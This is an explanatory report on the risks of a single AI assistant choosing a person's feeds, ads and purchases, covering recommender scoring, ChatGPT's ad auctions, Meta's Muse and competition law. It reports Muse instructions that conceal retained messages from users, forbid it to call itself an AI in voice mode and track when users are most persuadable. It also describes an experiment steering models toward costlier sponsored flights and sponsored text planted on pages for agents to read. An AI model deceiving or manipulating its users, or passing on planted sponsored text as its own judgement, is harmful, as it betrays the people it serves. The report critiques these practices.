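# Risks when one AI chooses a person's feeds, ads and entertainment

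## What it means for one AI to choose a person's feeds, ads and entertainment

A mediating AI is an AI system that selects, summarises or acts on media and offers on a person's behalf. For most of the internet's history, one company's software ordered a person's social posts, another's suggested films, and a separate advertising system chose the ads. Since mid-2026, several large companies have released AI assistants that can take over parts of all these jobs, and some of those companies also own the feeds and sell the ads.

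Suppose a user lets one assistant choose her feeds, ads and entertainment. At seven in the morning it sends her five news items, each a two-sentence summary of an article she will never open. In the evening she asks for something to watch, and it suggests a documentary, with a comedy as a fallback. Earlier in the week she saved a short cooking video on Instagram. The assistant has since turned the recipe into a grocery list, found a shop and filled a basket. It now asks for permission to pay, and she agrees. She has seen eight things that day and doesn't know what else she could have read, watched or bought.

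The day is invented, but its last part is close to a real feature. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement for the company's assistant, describes how the assistant turns a saved Instagram recipe video into a grocery list and, once the user approves, pays through Link, Stripe's payment service.

### The basic parts

A feed is a stream of posts, videos or articles that a service refills as the person scrolls. A recommender is the software that scores and orders the items. It usually works in two passes. A quick filter cuts millions of items to hundreds, and then a slower model predicts how likely the person is to click each remaining item, watch it to the end, reply to it or hide it. The recommender multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results for each item, and puts the item with the highest total at the top. The company sets the weights to suit its aims. Giving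 more weight to watch time, for example, moves gripping videos above short notes from friends.

An advertising auction decides which ads appear between posts. Each time a slot opens, advertisers' software submits bids, and the platform typically multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click. A bid of $2 a click with a 1% chance is worth 2 cents to the platform, so it loses to a bid of 50 cents with a 6% chance, which is worth 3 cents. The recommender and the auction both personalise their choices using a profile, the stored record of a person's history, inferred interests and habits.

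An AI assistant is a program, built on a language model, that answers requests in ordinary language. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre, describes assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini as largely reactive, meaning that they respond when a person types a prompt. A personal agent is an assistant that can also take actions such as browsing, messaging and buying, and many personal agents start work without a prompt. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

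Much of this depends on agentic browsing, in which an AI opens, reads and acts on web pages in place of the person. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, Muse has a browser, a file system and a terminal, so it can move through a site and fill in forms. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's agents can sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored. The ads and "read next" links on those pages then reach the AI, and the person gets what the AI passes on. A mediating AI's operator is the company that runs it and sets its instructions and aims.

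### How an assistant's choice differs from a ranked list

An assistant shows a person fewer options than a feed does. In a few minutes on a feed, she scrolls past dozens of posts and sees that they exist, even if she ignores most of them. An assistant typically returns a handful of options or just one. The sample screen in SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) includes a message from an agent that has been looking for a flat in San Francisco. The message lists three places and recommends one. The screen doesn't show the user how many flats the agent looked at or why it left out the others.

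Ranked lists also hide things, since hardly anyone scrolls to the four-hundredth item, but a user can keep scrolling. With an assistant, she has to think to ask for more. If she does, she can get more than a feed would give her, such as ten more flats, the reasons for the ranking, or the case against the top choice. How much her options narrow therefore depends on both her habits and the software.

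The assistant also rewrites what it selects. In a feed, each article appears under its publisher's name with its own headline and picture, so readers can tell five outlets apart. In a briefing, the assistant presents all five in the same voice and chooses which fact to put first and which to leave out. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Agentic Information Future* suggests that agents that synthesise information could disrupt or even replace social media and search, the current gatekeepers.

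An agent can also act for the user, so a bad choice can end in a purchase or an email that the user can't take back, whereas a bad recommendation in a feed wastes a few seconds. Operators have responded with approval steps, and Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything. This protects against unwanted spending, but it offers less protection against poor selection, because the user approves the basket without having seen the search that filled it. Meta also promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, but the trail need not include options that Muse passed over, since those aren't actions.

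### One assistant, one operator, one value system

People who worry about "a single AI" between a person and the world can mean quite different things by it. If a news briefing about a strike gives the employer's account and leaves out the union's, how much damage that does depends on what there is only one of.

**One assistant per person.** A person who relies on one assistant for news, entertainment and shopping loses the chance to check one source against another. Someone who reads a newspaper, scrolls a feed and searches a shop's website uses three systems that make different mistakes, and sooner or later one of them shows her what another left out. If a single assistant selects everything she sees, she may never come across what it omits. Commercial manipulation also becomes easier, since an assistant with access to her messages could time an offer for a week when she is struggling.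 These risks could arise even in a market with a hundred competing assistants, if each person used only one.

**One operator across many people.** Here a single company's assistant serves a large part of the public. If it leaves out half of the strike story, millions of people miss that half on the same morning. The company also has power over everyone who needs to reach those people. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, expects that such a company could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers in its answers, and set prices using what it has learned about each customer.

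The market for AI agents, broadly defined, is already concentrated. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, estimated in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. But that figure covers tools for writing text and code as well as personal agents, and it predates the September launches by Meta and OpenAI. It is better evidence of which companies start with an advantage than of which will choose people's news. The companies may also be less independent than a count of them suggests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) points out that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft aim either to build the leading agents themselves or to steer the companies that do, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

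**One value system shared by rival operators.** A model's value system is the stable set of preferences it shows when it selects and frames content, whether they come from training, written rules or the operator's instructions. Rival companies train on much of the same text and often tune their models towards similar ideas of a good answer. If their models end up with the same leanings, a user who suspects that her news briefing is one-sided about a strike can switch to a competitor and read the same account. The harm is that the whole public gets content selected and framed in the same way, which can happen without a monopoly or bad intent.

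Each of these conditions can occur without the others. A person who uses four assistants from four companies doesn't depend on any single product, but may still get the same view of the world from all of them. A company that served an entire country could in principle let each user set her own assistant's outlook, which would vary the briefings without reducing the company's market power. One assistant can also use several models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that OpenAI's agents now route tasks to different underlying models to save computing power, though OpenAI trained all of them. A remedy for one condition may not fix another. For example, breaking up a dominant operator would not help someone who still asks one assistant about everything.

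### What the products of December 2026 control

Colville counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have released personal agents since mid-2026. These companies differ widely in what else they own. Colville's inventory lists 29 Google products alongside its assistant Gemini, and 18 Microsoft products alongside Copilot. OpenAI has ChatGPT and a large audience, but no social network or video service of comparable size.

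Meta's agent, Muse, is the one most closely tied to a feed. *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how it connects to a user's Facebook and Instagram profiles. By November 2026 it had appeared in some users' Instagram messages, where it offers to catch them up on memes, according to TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*. Meta's EU announcement, *Meet Muse* (2026), suggests using it to find clothes from saved Instagram videos, in which case Meta runs both the feed and the agent that finds the products.

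xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, makes Grok Bot and has the same owner as the social network X. GadgetBond's *Grok Bot now works with X* (2026) shows the bot summarising a user's bookmarks on X. The table combines what each operator owns with what its agent can reach on other companies' sites.

| Agent and operator | Feeds | Ads | Entertainment | Browsing | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
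| Muse (Meta) | Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Sells ads across its apps | Instagram and Facebook video | Muse's own browser in Meta's cloud | Through Stripe's Link, with approval |
| Dots (OpenAI) | No large social feed | Began selling ads in ChatGPT in 2026 | No large video or music service | Browses and signs in to sites | Through ChatGPT Wallet in the US, with approval |
| Gemini with Personal Intelligence (Google) | YouTube, Google News | Sells ads in Search and on YouTube | YouTube, Google TV, Play | Owns Chrome and Search | Owns Shopping, Flights, Hotels and Google Pay |
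| Copilot (Microsoft) | LinkedIn, MSN | Sells ads on Bing, MSN and LinkedIn | Xbox | Owns Edge and Bing | No general marketplace |
| Grok Bot (SpaceXAI) | X | X sells ads | Video on X | Signs in to and works on websites | Through Stripe's Link |

Companies that sell ads differ on whether they use data from their AI products to target them. Meta says that Muse does not share conversations, or the data on its dedicated machine, with the company's ad systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* notes alongside that promise that Meta built the world's largest behavioural advertising business. Google, by contrast, will use email and photo data to target ads where its Personal Intelligence setting is on, according to Sattelberg (2026) in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*. This optional setting lets Gemini and Google Search draw on a person's own data, and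 Stein (2026), in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, says users can also connect Google Wallet and Drive.

No product yet runs all of these channels for most people. Although Meta and Google own both feeds and assistants, recommenders still order Instagram and YouTube, and Meta's launch announcement doesn't say that Muse is taking over that job. Purchasing through assistants is also limited. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes purchases through ChatGPT Wallet as a feature for US subscribers, and the French authority found in July that agents able to carry out purchases had not yet reached the French market. Grok Bot's November release announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), is mainly about office teams.

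Rival platforms also keep agents out. A Lawfare article reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed its terms to stop outside AI companies from using data from Slack, its workplace messaging service. An agent that can't use the largest online shop can't do all of a person's shopping, however capable it is. Still, Colville describes the companies' goal as one assistant that is the only interface for most of a person's digital needs.

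### Where the main views part

People who agree on most of these facts still disagree about what to fear. Colville and the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warn of monopoly, in which one or a few companies control the agents and, through them, markets and political information. Others worry about media plurality, which means that no single owner or voice dominates what the public sees. They argue that a market can be competitive by economic standards and still leave people hearing too few voices. A third group thinks ownership is secondary, because models with the same values would narrow what people see no matter who sold them.

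Others think a single assistant could protect people, provided it answers to the user and not to a platform. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* recommends that policymakers either require that loyalty or make sure users know when an agent is working for a corporation. Some think the alarm is premature because few people yet let an assistant choose their media and the market is still changing. In their view, rules written around today's companies could soon be out of date, as ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* warns about the EU's existing law on digital gatekeepers.

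## How feeds, ads and browsing come to share one profile

A mediating AI runs in a loop. It collects what a person says and does, infers a profile, scores the items it could show, and matches ads to the moment. Then it answers or acts, records how the person responds, and updates the profile. Feeds and ad systems have long worked in much the same way, but people explain themselves to an assistant in full sentences, and it can spend their money.

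If a woman tells her assistant that her knee hurts after running, the remark could lead to advice on stretching, an ad for shoes, a video of rehabilitation exercises and a week of running posts in her feed. The result depends on which company runs the assistant and what that company shares between its own systems.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Some steps are documented in files, code or legal terms that journalists, researchers or users have read. For many others, the only evidence is the company's own statement. The rest is inference of varying strength.

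### From a remark to a profile

Search engines and social networks learn different things about a customer. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* explains that a search query states what someone wants right now, but in compressed form. A social network predicts what she might be open to buying, using her activity on the network and the sales data that shops send back. A chat can reveal both what she wants now and what else she might buy. A runner asking about shoes may also mention her knee, a half-marathon in April and that money is tight, and the assistant may still have all of that on file in March.

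A personal agent can also read her email and messages. The best-documented case is Muse, because Meta lets users open the files that hold the agent's notes and instructions. Based on those instructions, TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse updates its dossiers every hour on the user and on the people she has mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The entries cover how she met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in her social group. The dossiers can include people who don't use Muse. Meta also directs the agent to infer goals the user has never stated and to review the day's conversations each night.

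As an invented example, the runner's dossier might include a note about her knee, a page on the sister she trains with, and a guess that she wants to get fit before a wedding. TIME analysed Muse's instructions, which are good evidence of what Meta designed the agent to do but don't show how accurate the finished dossiers are.

A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings. Meta said Muse remembers what matters to the user so that it can help her, including information about others that she chooses to share, and that each user decides how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget specific things. The sister, though, has made no such choice. Even after Muse is told to forget something, the original message can stay in the chat, and TIME found an instruction not to point this out to the user.

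Meta's promise to keep Muse data out of its ad systems covers these dossiers, and the company says they don't reach other users' agents. A user can't verify that from her own Muse files, which show what the agent wrote about her but not what Meta's ad software receives. Meta has said that later in 2026 it will offer encryption that would stop even the company from reading Muse data. That would give the promise some technical backing, but the option wasn't available when TIME published in October.

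### What Meta passes from chats to feeds

Meta applies a different rule to Meta AI, the chatbot built into its social apps. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's interactions with its generative AI features to personalise both the content and the ads they see. More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month at the time of the announcement. Meta's recommendation systems use these chats alongside likes, posts and page follows, according to PPC Land's *Meta plans to use AI chat data for ad targeting starting December*. For example, someone who chats about hiking may then see posts from hiking groups or ads for boots, according to Digital Watch's *Meta to use AI interactions for content and ad recommendations*.

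The legal terms match the announcement. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers a user's prompts, the AI's responses, the actions she requests, her feedback and what other people tell the AI about her. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found the same change in Instagram's policy.

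WhatsApp activity affects recommendations elsewhere only if the user has connected WhatsApp to Accounts Center, which links her Meta accounts, Marketing-Interactive reports. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who ask chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, notes two more limits. Meta left out users in the UK, the EU and South Korea, and it says it won't use conversations about sensitive topics such as health, political views or sexual orientation for advertising. The study adds that it is unclear how Meta will enforce that exclusion of sensitive topics.

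The knee remark could reasonably be classed as health, because it mentions pain, or as a hobby, because it mentions running. If Meta's software classes it as health, the exclusion should keep it from affecting her ads, but if the software classes it as running, she could see ads for shoes, just as a chat about hiking can lead to ads for boots. She has no easy way to find out which one the software chose. The exclusion applies to conversations, so if she watches a rehabilitation video on Instagram to the end, that counts as ordinary feed activity, and she will probably see more such videos whatever she told the chatbot.

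Meta may use what a user tells one of its assistants, Meta AI, to shape her ads, but it says it does not use what she tells its other assistant, Muse, for ads. Muse can, however, use data from the feed. TechRadar's *Meta slides Muse AI into Instagram direct messages* describes how it can suggest meals, trips and outfits based on the user's Instagram activity.

Purchases may also reach the ad system indirectly. If Muse buys shoes for the runner and the shop reports its sales to Meta, the purchase could enter her advertising profile without Muse sharing anything. This is an inference from how shops already report sales to social networks, not a documented practice.

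### One score with four terms

The weighted sum that orders a feed extends to answers and ads. Real systems use separate models for each job and many more inputs, but a simplified formula shows where the different pressures enter:

score = (a × relevance) + (b × expected engagement) + (c × advertiser bid) + operator policy

Relevance is how well an item fits the request. Expected engagement covers what feeds already predict, such as clicks and replies. The bid is what an advertiser offers to pay, which is zero for unpaid items. Operator policy is a bonus or penalty that the company adds for its own reasons. For example, the company could boost its own video service, or ban ads beside health questions, which acts as a penalty so large that the ad can't win.

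The weights a, b and c depend on the job. All the numbers in the table are invented. Each input runs from 0 to 1, the policy term is zero, and the brackets give a, b and c in that order.

| Item | Relevance | Engagement | Bid | Score in an answer (1, 0, 0) | Score in a feed (0.3, 0.7, 0) | Score in an ad-funded list (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physiotherapist's exercise guide | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
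| Video: "How I ruined my knees" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Sponsored running shoes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

The guide scores highest in the answer, the video in the feed, and the shoes in the ad-funded list, although the profile and the three items are the same in all three. Policy can overturn any of these results. If the operator gave its commercial partners' products a bonus of 0.4, the shoes would score 1.0 in the answer and beat the guide, even though bids don't affect scores there.

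Models do follow such policies when an operator sets them. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues used a mild instruction to steer 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended it. The experiment doesn't show that any particular company steers its models this way.

In January 2026, X published code for a version of its feed formula. A model built on the design of Grok predicts how likely a user is to like, reply to, repost or block each post. The post's final score is a weighted sum of those predictions, which matches the engagement term in the formula above. The model uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares, not her conversations with the Grok chatbot. Meta carries the content of chats over to its feeds, whereas X's published code reuses the technology behind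 its chatbot to rank posts. Only X can confirm that the live feed runs this code unchanged.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults in the US on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The company says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that it matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. Someone researching recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. Ads are labelled and appear below the answer. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but cannot access chats. Users can turn personalisation off or delete their ad data.

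More details about how ChatGPT selects ads came out in October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning), then uses them to look up ads that might fit. In a separate step, a language model interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a custom model that works out what the user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the ad auctions.

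OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls this a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. The standard form multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance, and the highest score wins. A feed's ad auction weights bids in much the same way, but not by relevance. The winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose a shoe shop bids $4 a click with a relevance of 0.5, and a coaching app bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The app wins with a score of 2.4 to the shop's 2.0. It pays $2.50 a click, because $2.50 times its relevance of 0.8 equals the shop's score.

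OpenAI recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click for ChatGPT ads. Advertisers can describe the conversations in which their product would be useful, but they can't buy a place in a specific one. According to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, its own system makes every decision about ad delivery, even when an agency or another technology firm handles the campaign.

The runner should not see an ad beside her question about the knee, since OpenAI said at launch that ads could not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. But if she comes back an hour later and asks which shoes suit someone who runs 20 kilometres a week, a shoe ad could appear. If personalisation is on, the system may draw on her past chats to choose it. OpenAI didn't specify in its launch post whether those can include remarks about health, so her question about the knee might still affect which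 ads she sees later.

The exclusion also depends on the software recognising a sensitive topic. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how a language model could do that reliably across the billions of highly personal questions people submit each day. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported on ads that had little to do with the conversation. An irrelevant ad is a less serious failure than an ad beside a health question, but both can happen when the software misidentifies the topic of a chat.

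Even so, the business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on August 31 that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. On October 21, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The advertiser count includes everyone who has run a campaign since launch, so the number advertising at any one time is probably lower. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives a total of 83 countries, but its own September figure of 63 plus the 26 new ones makes 89. It also reports that there were 20,000 advertisers in late August.

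The profile behind the ads also seems to have widened. By August, OpenAI described using "context from the user's broader ChatGPT experience", depending on her country and settings. It had also added custom audiences, which on other ad platforms typically let a business target people on its own customer list.

In September, OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, an ad format that goes further than a card under an answer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced the format, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The commercial purpose should be plain at the start because she chose to click, but she may then tell a shoe company's agent about her knee, her race and her budget. When OpenAI promised in February that advertisers would not see people's chats, advertisers had no part in the conversation.

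### Keeping ads out of the answer

OpenAI's central promise is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. EconoTimes reports that the ad system runs separately from the one that writes replies, so a delay or outage in the ads doesn't slow a response. This separation makes the promise easier to keep, but the account of it comes from OpenAI, and users can't confirm it from what they see on screen.

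Other companies set different limits on ads. Qiu and Mei (2026) compared what the main AI services had published about ads by May 2026 in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. Microsoft's Copilot places ads below the answer and picks them using the whole conversation in that session. Google can show ads above, below and, in some countries, within the AI Overviews at the top of its search results. Anthropic has ruled out ads in Claude and advertiser influence on its answers. Qiu and Mei knew of no working service that had disclosed an open auction for sponsored content inside the text of an answer, although researchers have designed several such auctions. In one type, advertisers compete over individual tokens, the word fragments a model builds sentences from.

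Qiu and Mei also give a definition of commercial influence that makes clear why the promise is hard to check. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the conversation. The influence of a commercial intervention is then

P(x | intervention, u, c) − P(x | no intervention, u, c)

where P is the probability that the assistant recommends the product or that the user selects it. If an assistant recommends a certain shoe in 30 of 100 comparable chats with the intervention and in 20 of 100 without it, the influence is 10 percentage points. An outsider can count the 30 by running test conversations. The 20 is much harder to find, because it requires a version of the assistant without the intervention, which normally only the operator has.

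Besides paid ads, the definition includes self-preferencing, in which an operator favours its own products without outside payment, and steering by third parties who plant text where the model will read it. A promise that ads don't influence answers doesn't cover either practice. OpenAI could keep that promise while ChatGPT still favoured shops that use OpenAI's own checkout. This example is hypothetical, but OpenAI does have a commercial interest in where people buy.

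It is also unclear how long the separation will last. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, found the first ads harmless enough and compared the launch to Google's 25 years earlier, but it bothered him that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways for businesses to interact with users. Sponsored Agents followed seven months later. In October, OpenAI announced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as clearly labelled and separate from the image. The formats have multiplied, as Battelle expected, but OpenAI has so far left its pledge about answers in place.

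### When an agent reads the ad

The next step in the loop is for the AI to act on the person's behalf. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse can even negotiate for its user. If the runner asks an agent to find her some shoes, the agent visits the shops and reads the reviews, so an ad on one of those pages can only work by influencing the agent.

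Some publishers now sell ads for that audience. TIME, which also analysed Muse, has served them since July 28, 2026. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) is based on an interview with Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer. TIME keeps a plain-text version of its pages for machines and gives about 70 AI agents access to it. The ads on those pages are short statements of fact that a brand has verified, and they are labelled as sponsored. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were the first buyers.

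TIME developed the ads with a startup called Mobian, which first compares a brand's own message with AI models' answers about the brand. Mobian runs dozens of prompts through the major models and looks for answers that omit the brand, describe it unfavourably or get facts wrong. The ad then supplies text that the brand wants the models to use. Advertisers have no guarantee that any of it will appear in an answer.

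Perplexity, an AI search company that licenses TIME's articles, called the ads deceptive. Howard disagrees and says TIME showed Perplexity the human and machine versions of a page side by side. He considers this the most transparent way to present such information to a crawler, the software that fetches pages for an AI. He adds that Perplexity's crawlers haven't slowed down since.

Howard has a good case about the crawler, which can read the label. But the person who asked the question sees only the assistant's answer, and if the assistant repeats the bank's claim without the label, she has received an ad without knowing it. The assistant may also notice the label and discard the text, in which case the advertiser has paid for nothing. TIME's product is therefore worth most to an advertiser when the assistant uses the sponsored text, whether or not the answer includes the label.

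Howard also concludes that AI systems must be storing the articles they read and drawing on them later, because TIME sees more visits from AI services to some articles than citations of them. An undercount of citations would also explain the gap, since a publisher can't see most of what assistants tell people in private chats. If Howard is right, a sponsored claim could reappear weeks later, away from the page that labelled it as sponsored.

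None of this money goes to the company that runs the assistant. That company could refuse all advertising and still pass on sponsored text that its agent read on a publisher's page.

### Learning from the response

The feedback loop is complete once the system learns what the person did. This is simple for a feed, which can record whether she watched a video or scrolled past it. Purchases that follow an ad in a chat usually happen on another company's website, so the shop has to report them. OpenAI offers shops a tracking pixel, which is a small piece of code on their pages, and a direct data connection. Newsroom America lists Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp among the firms that now help advertisers send their sales data to ChatGPT Ads.

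Advertisers send OpenAI records of purchases and get only totals back. This keeps the runner's chats from the shoe shop, but OpenAI can learn what she asked, which ad she clicked and whether she bought anything. By August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or outcomes, so these signals now guide much of the ad system. We can only infer how far OpenAI adds individual purchases to a user's lasting profile.

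TIME found that Muse also keeps track of which prompts get a user to act. Meta's instructions include an invented note as an example for the agent to follow, which reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Meta also directs Muse to bond with the user by noticing inside jokes and memorable phrases. In voice mode, Muse must never refer to itself as an AI.

The agents pool what they learn. Meta instructs them to remove names and other identifying details and then share general lessons, such as when nudges are most persuasive. Meta's spokesperson told TIME that the company uses these lessons to improve the overall product, and that they don't pass directly from one user's machine to another's. Removing names protects the runner's privacy, but Meta can still learn how to persuade people like her. A lesson such as "injured runners answer reminders late in the evening" contains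 no names and could apply to thousands of users.

She may be glad of this, since a ten o'clock reminder to do her knee exercises could be the most useful thing Muse does for her all day. But a shoe shop would also like to know when she is easiest to persuade, and for now only Meta's assurance about its advertising system keeps that knowledge from being used for ads.

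## The view that the danger is monopoly, and what competition law can do

A user who doesn't trust Meta's assurance about Muse can, for now, switch to another company's agent. People who see monopoly as the main danger expect switching to become harder, and they want authorities to act before it does. Colville, who summarises the Open Markets Institute's November report on AI agents, grants that agents could save people a great deal of time and that operators have reason to behave well while users can easily leave, but the argument is about what happens once users can't.

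### From a set of products to political leverage

The argument starts with the products the companies already own. Colville's inventory lists 29 from Google and 18 from Microsoft. Some, such as Android and Windows, can put an assistant in front of people, and others, such as Gmail and Outlook, can give it data that rivals can't get. The count is a crude measure, since Google's note-taking app counts as much as Search. Owning devices also doesn't guarantee a good assistant. Colville notes that Apple is still struggling to make Siri work.

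People often summon an assistant with a button or a spoken wake word, and the company that controls that default gets the question before the user has compared alternatives. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, treats "who answers first" as one of two factors that decide what people see, along with how the assistant builds its answer and credits its sources. About 60% of Europe's mobile users have Android phones, where Google has kept many key features almost exclusively for Gemini, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Users can install a rival assistant, but unlike Gemini, it can't wake to a spoken command or order dinner through another app.

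The third step is exclusive data. In *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas*, Stucke, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, concentrates on Google's search index. A language model's training data stops at some date, so an assistant that needs recent facts sends queries to a search engine and writes its answer from the results, which developers call grounding. Stucke argues that only Google can supply grounding at the necessary scale and quality. Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect as many queries and clicks as Google collects in 13 months. In one week's sample of 3.7 million distinct search phrases, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

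Google could use this position to give Gemini better results than it gives rivals, charge rivals more, or refuse to supply them. It has already turned down OpenAI's request for a grounding partnership. Google also typically passes a model only the first ten results, so an outlet that it ranks on the second page can be missing from the answers of every assistant that relies on its search.

Stucke tested the point in October 2025 by asking three assistants to assess a blog post that mentioned the killing of the commentator Charlie Kirk the month before. Gemini handled it correctly, while ChatGPT and Claude told him Kirk was alive. The test used only one question, and the models are now out of date. It also doesn't distinguish an assistant that had no good search engine from one that had a search tool and didn't use it. Stucke cites Claude's explanation of its mistake, but a model's account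 of why it failed is weak evidence. OpenAI also responded to poor results from outside search providers by building its own index, which suggests that the barrier is high but not absolute.

Lock-in then grows with use. After two years, the runner's agent would have information about her knee, her races and her sister that a rival would have to collect from scratch. According to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, the French competition authority's July opinion describes how competing chatbots turn into something closer to a gateway. The opinion is advisory, and the authority does not accuse any company of breaking the law.

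An operator whose users are locked in has power over everyone who sells to them. Suppose a shop makes $30 on each pair of shoes and sells 60 pairs a week through one agent. A $15 commission on each pair would cost the shop $900 a week, but refusing to pay would cost it $1,800 if all those customers bought from other shops, so it pays. If more than half of them would find the shop through another agent, it does better to refuse. The commission an operator can charge therefore depends on how easily customers can switch agents, and so does the price it can charge for a better place in its recommendations.

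In the last, political step, Colville expects the companies that control agents to influence which political news people see and how it reaches them, a worry once raised about press barons. A newer worry is coercion. If people shop, run their homes and deal with government offices through one company's agent, that company, or a state with influence over it, could threaten to cut them off. Colville calls the companies' goal a "universal digital intermediary" and links the phrase to *Dilemmas of Delegation*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

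The product holdings and the Android restrictions are documented, but the commissions, the surveillance pricing and the coercion are Colville's predictions. Competition between models is also stronger than the argument might suggest. The OECD finds that prices have fallen and that the technical lead has changed hands repeatedly, although it too considers the structural risks real. ICLE sees no reason to assume that AI will develop as earlier platforms did. But Colville's argument is mainly about distribution, and a company could lose the lead in model quality every few months while still controlling what a phone's home button opens.

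### What a plaintiff would have to prove

In the United States, most such cases rest on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 2 forbids monopolisation. To violate it, a company must hold monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and must have acquired or kept that power wilfully, not just by making a better product. Judges usually infer monopoly power from a dominant share of a market that newcomers find hard to enter.

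A company can break competition law even if its product is free. Google Search costs users nothing, but Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default, as Fortune (2025) reports. An AI assistant is a difficult case because a plaintiff has to prove power in a defined market, and it is hard to decide which market an assistant is in. An assistant might handle 70% of the questions people put to assistants, 5% of online shopping and 10% of news reading. It would look dominant in the first market and minor in the other two, yet the harm Colville fears comes from one assistant doing all three for the same person.

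The doctrine of exclusive dealing, which covers contracts that shut rivals out of the channels they need, has the best record here. The government used it to win the search case. It works less well against a company that owns the channel. Meta can put Muse into Instagram without anyone's agreement, whereas Google needs a deal with Apple to reach iPhone users.

Tying fits that situation better. A seller ties when it supplies one product only on condition that the buyer also takes a separate one. Courts treat two things as separate products if enough customers would want them separately. In *Helena World Chronicle, LLC v. Google LLC*, brought by newspaper publishers, the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, are part of Search. It added that the Gemini chatbot "may very well be a separate product". A tying claim therefore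 becomes harder to make as a company builds its assistant more deeply into an existing service.

Force would also be hard to show, because a user who ignores Muse in her messages has not had to take anything. The same court suggested a more promising target when it recalled *Fotobom Media v. Google*, an earlier case it had allowed to proceed. The buyers in that case were phone manufacturers and carriers, and the plaintiff argued that they had to preload Google's keyboard to get a bundle of Google apps that no phone can sell without. It is easy to picture the same claim about an assistant. Even in *Fotobom*, though, Mehta called the evidence of Google's market share a close call.

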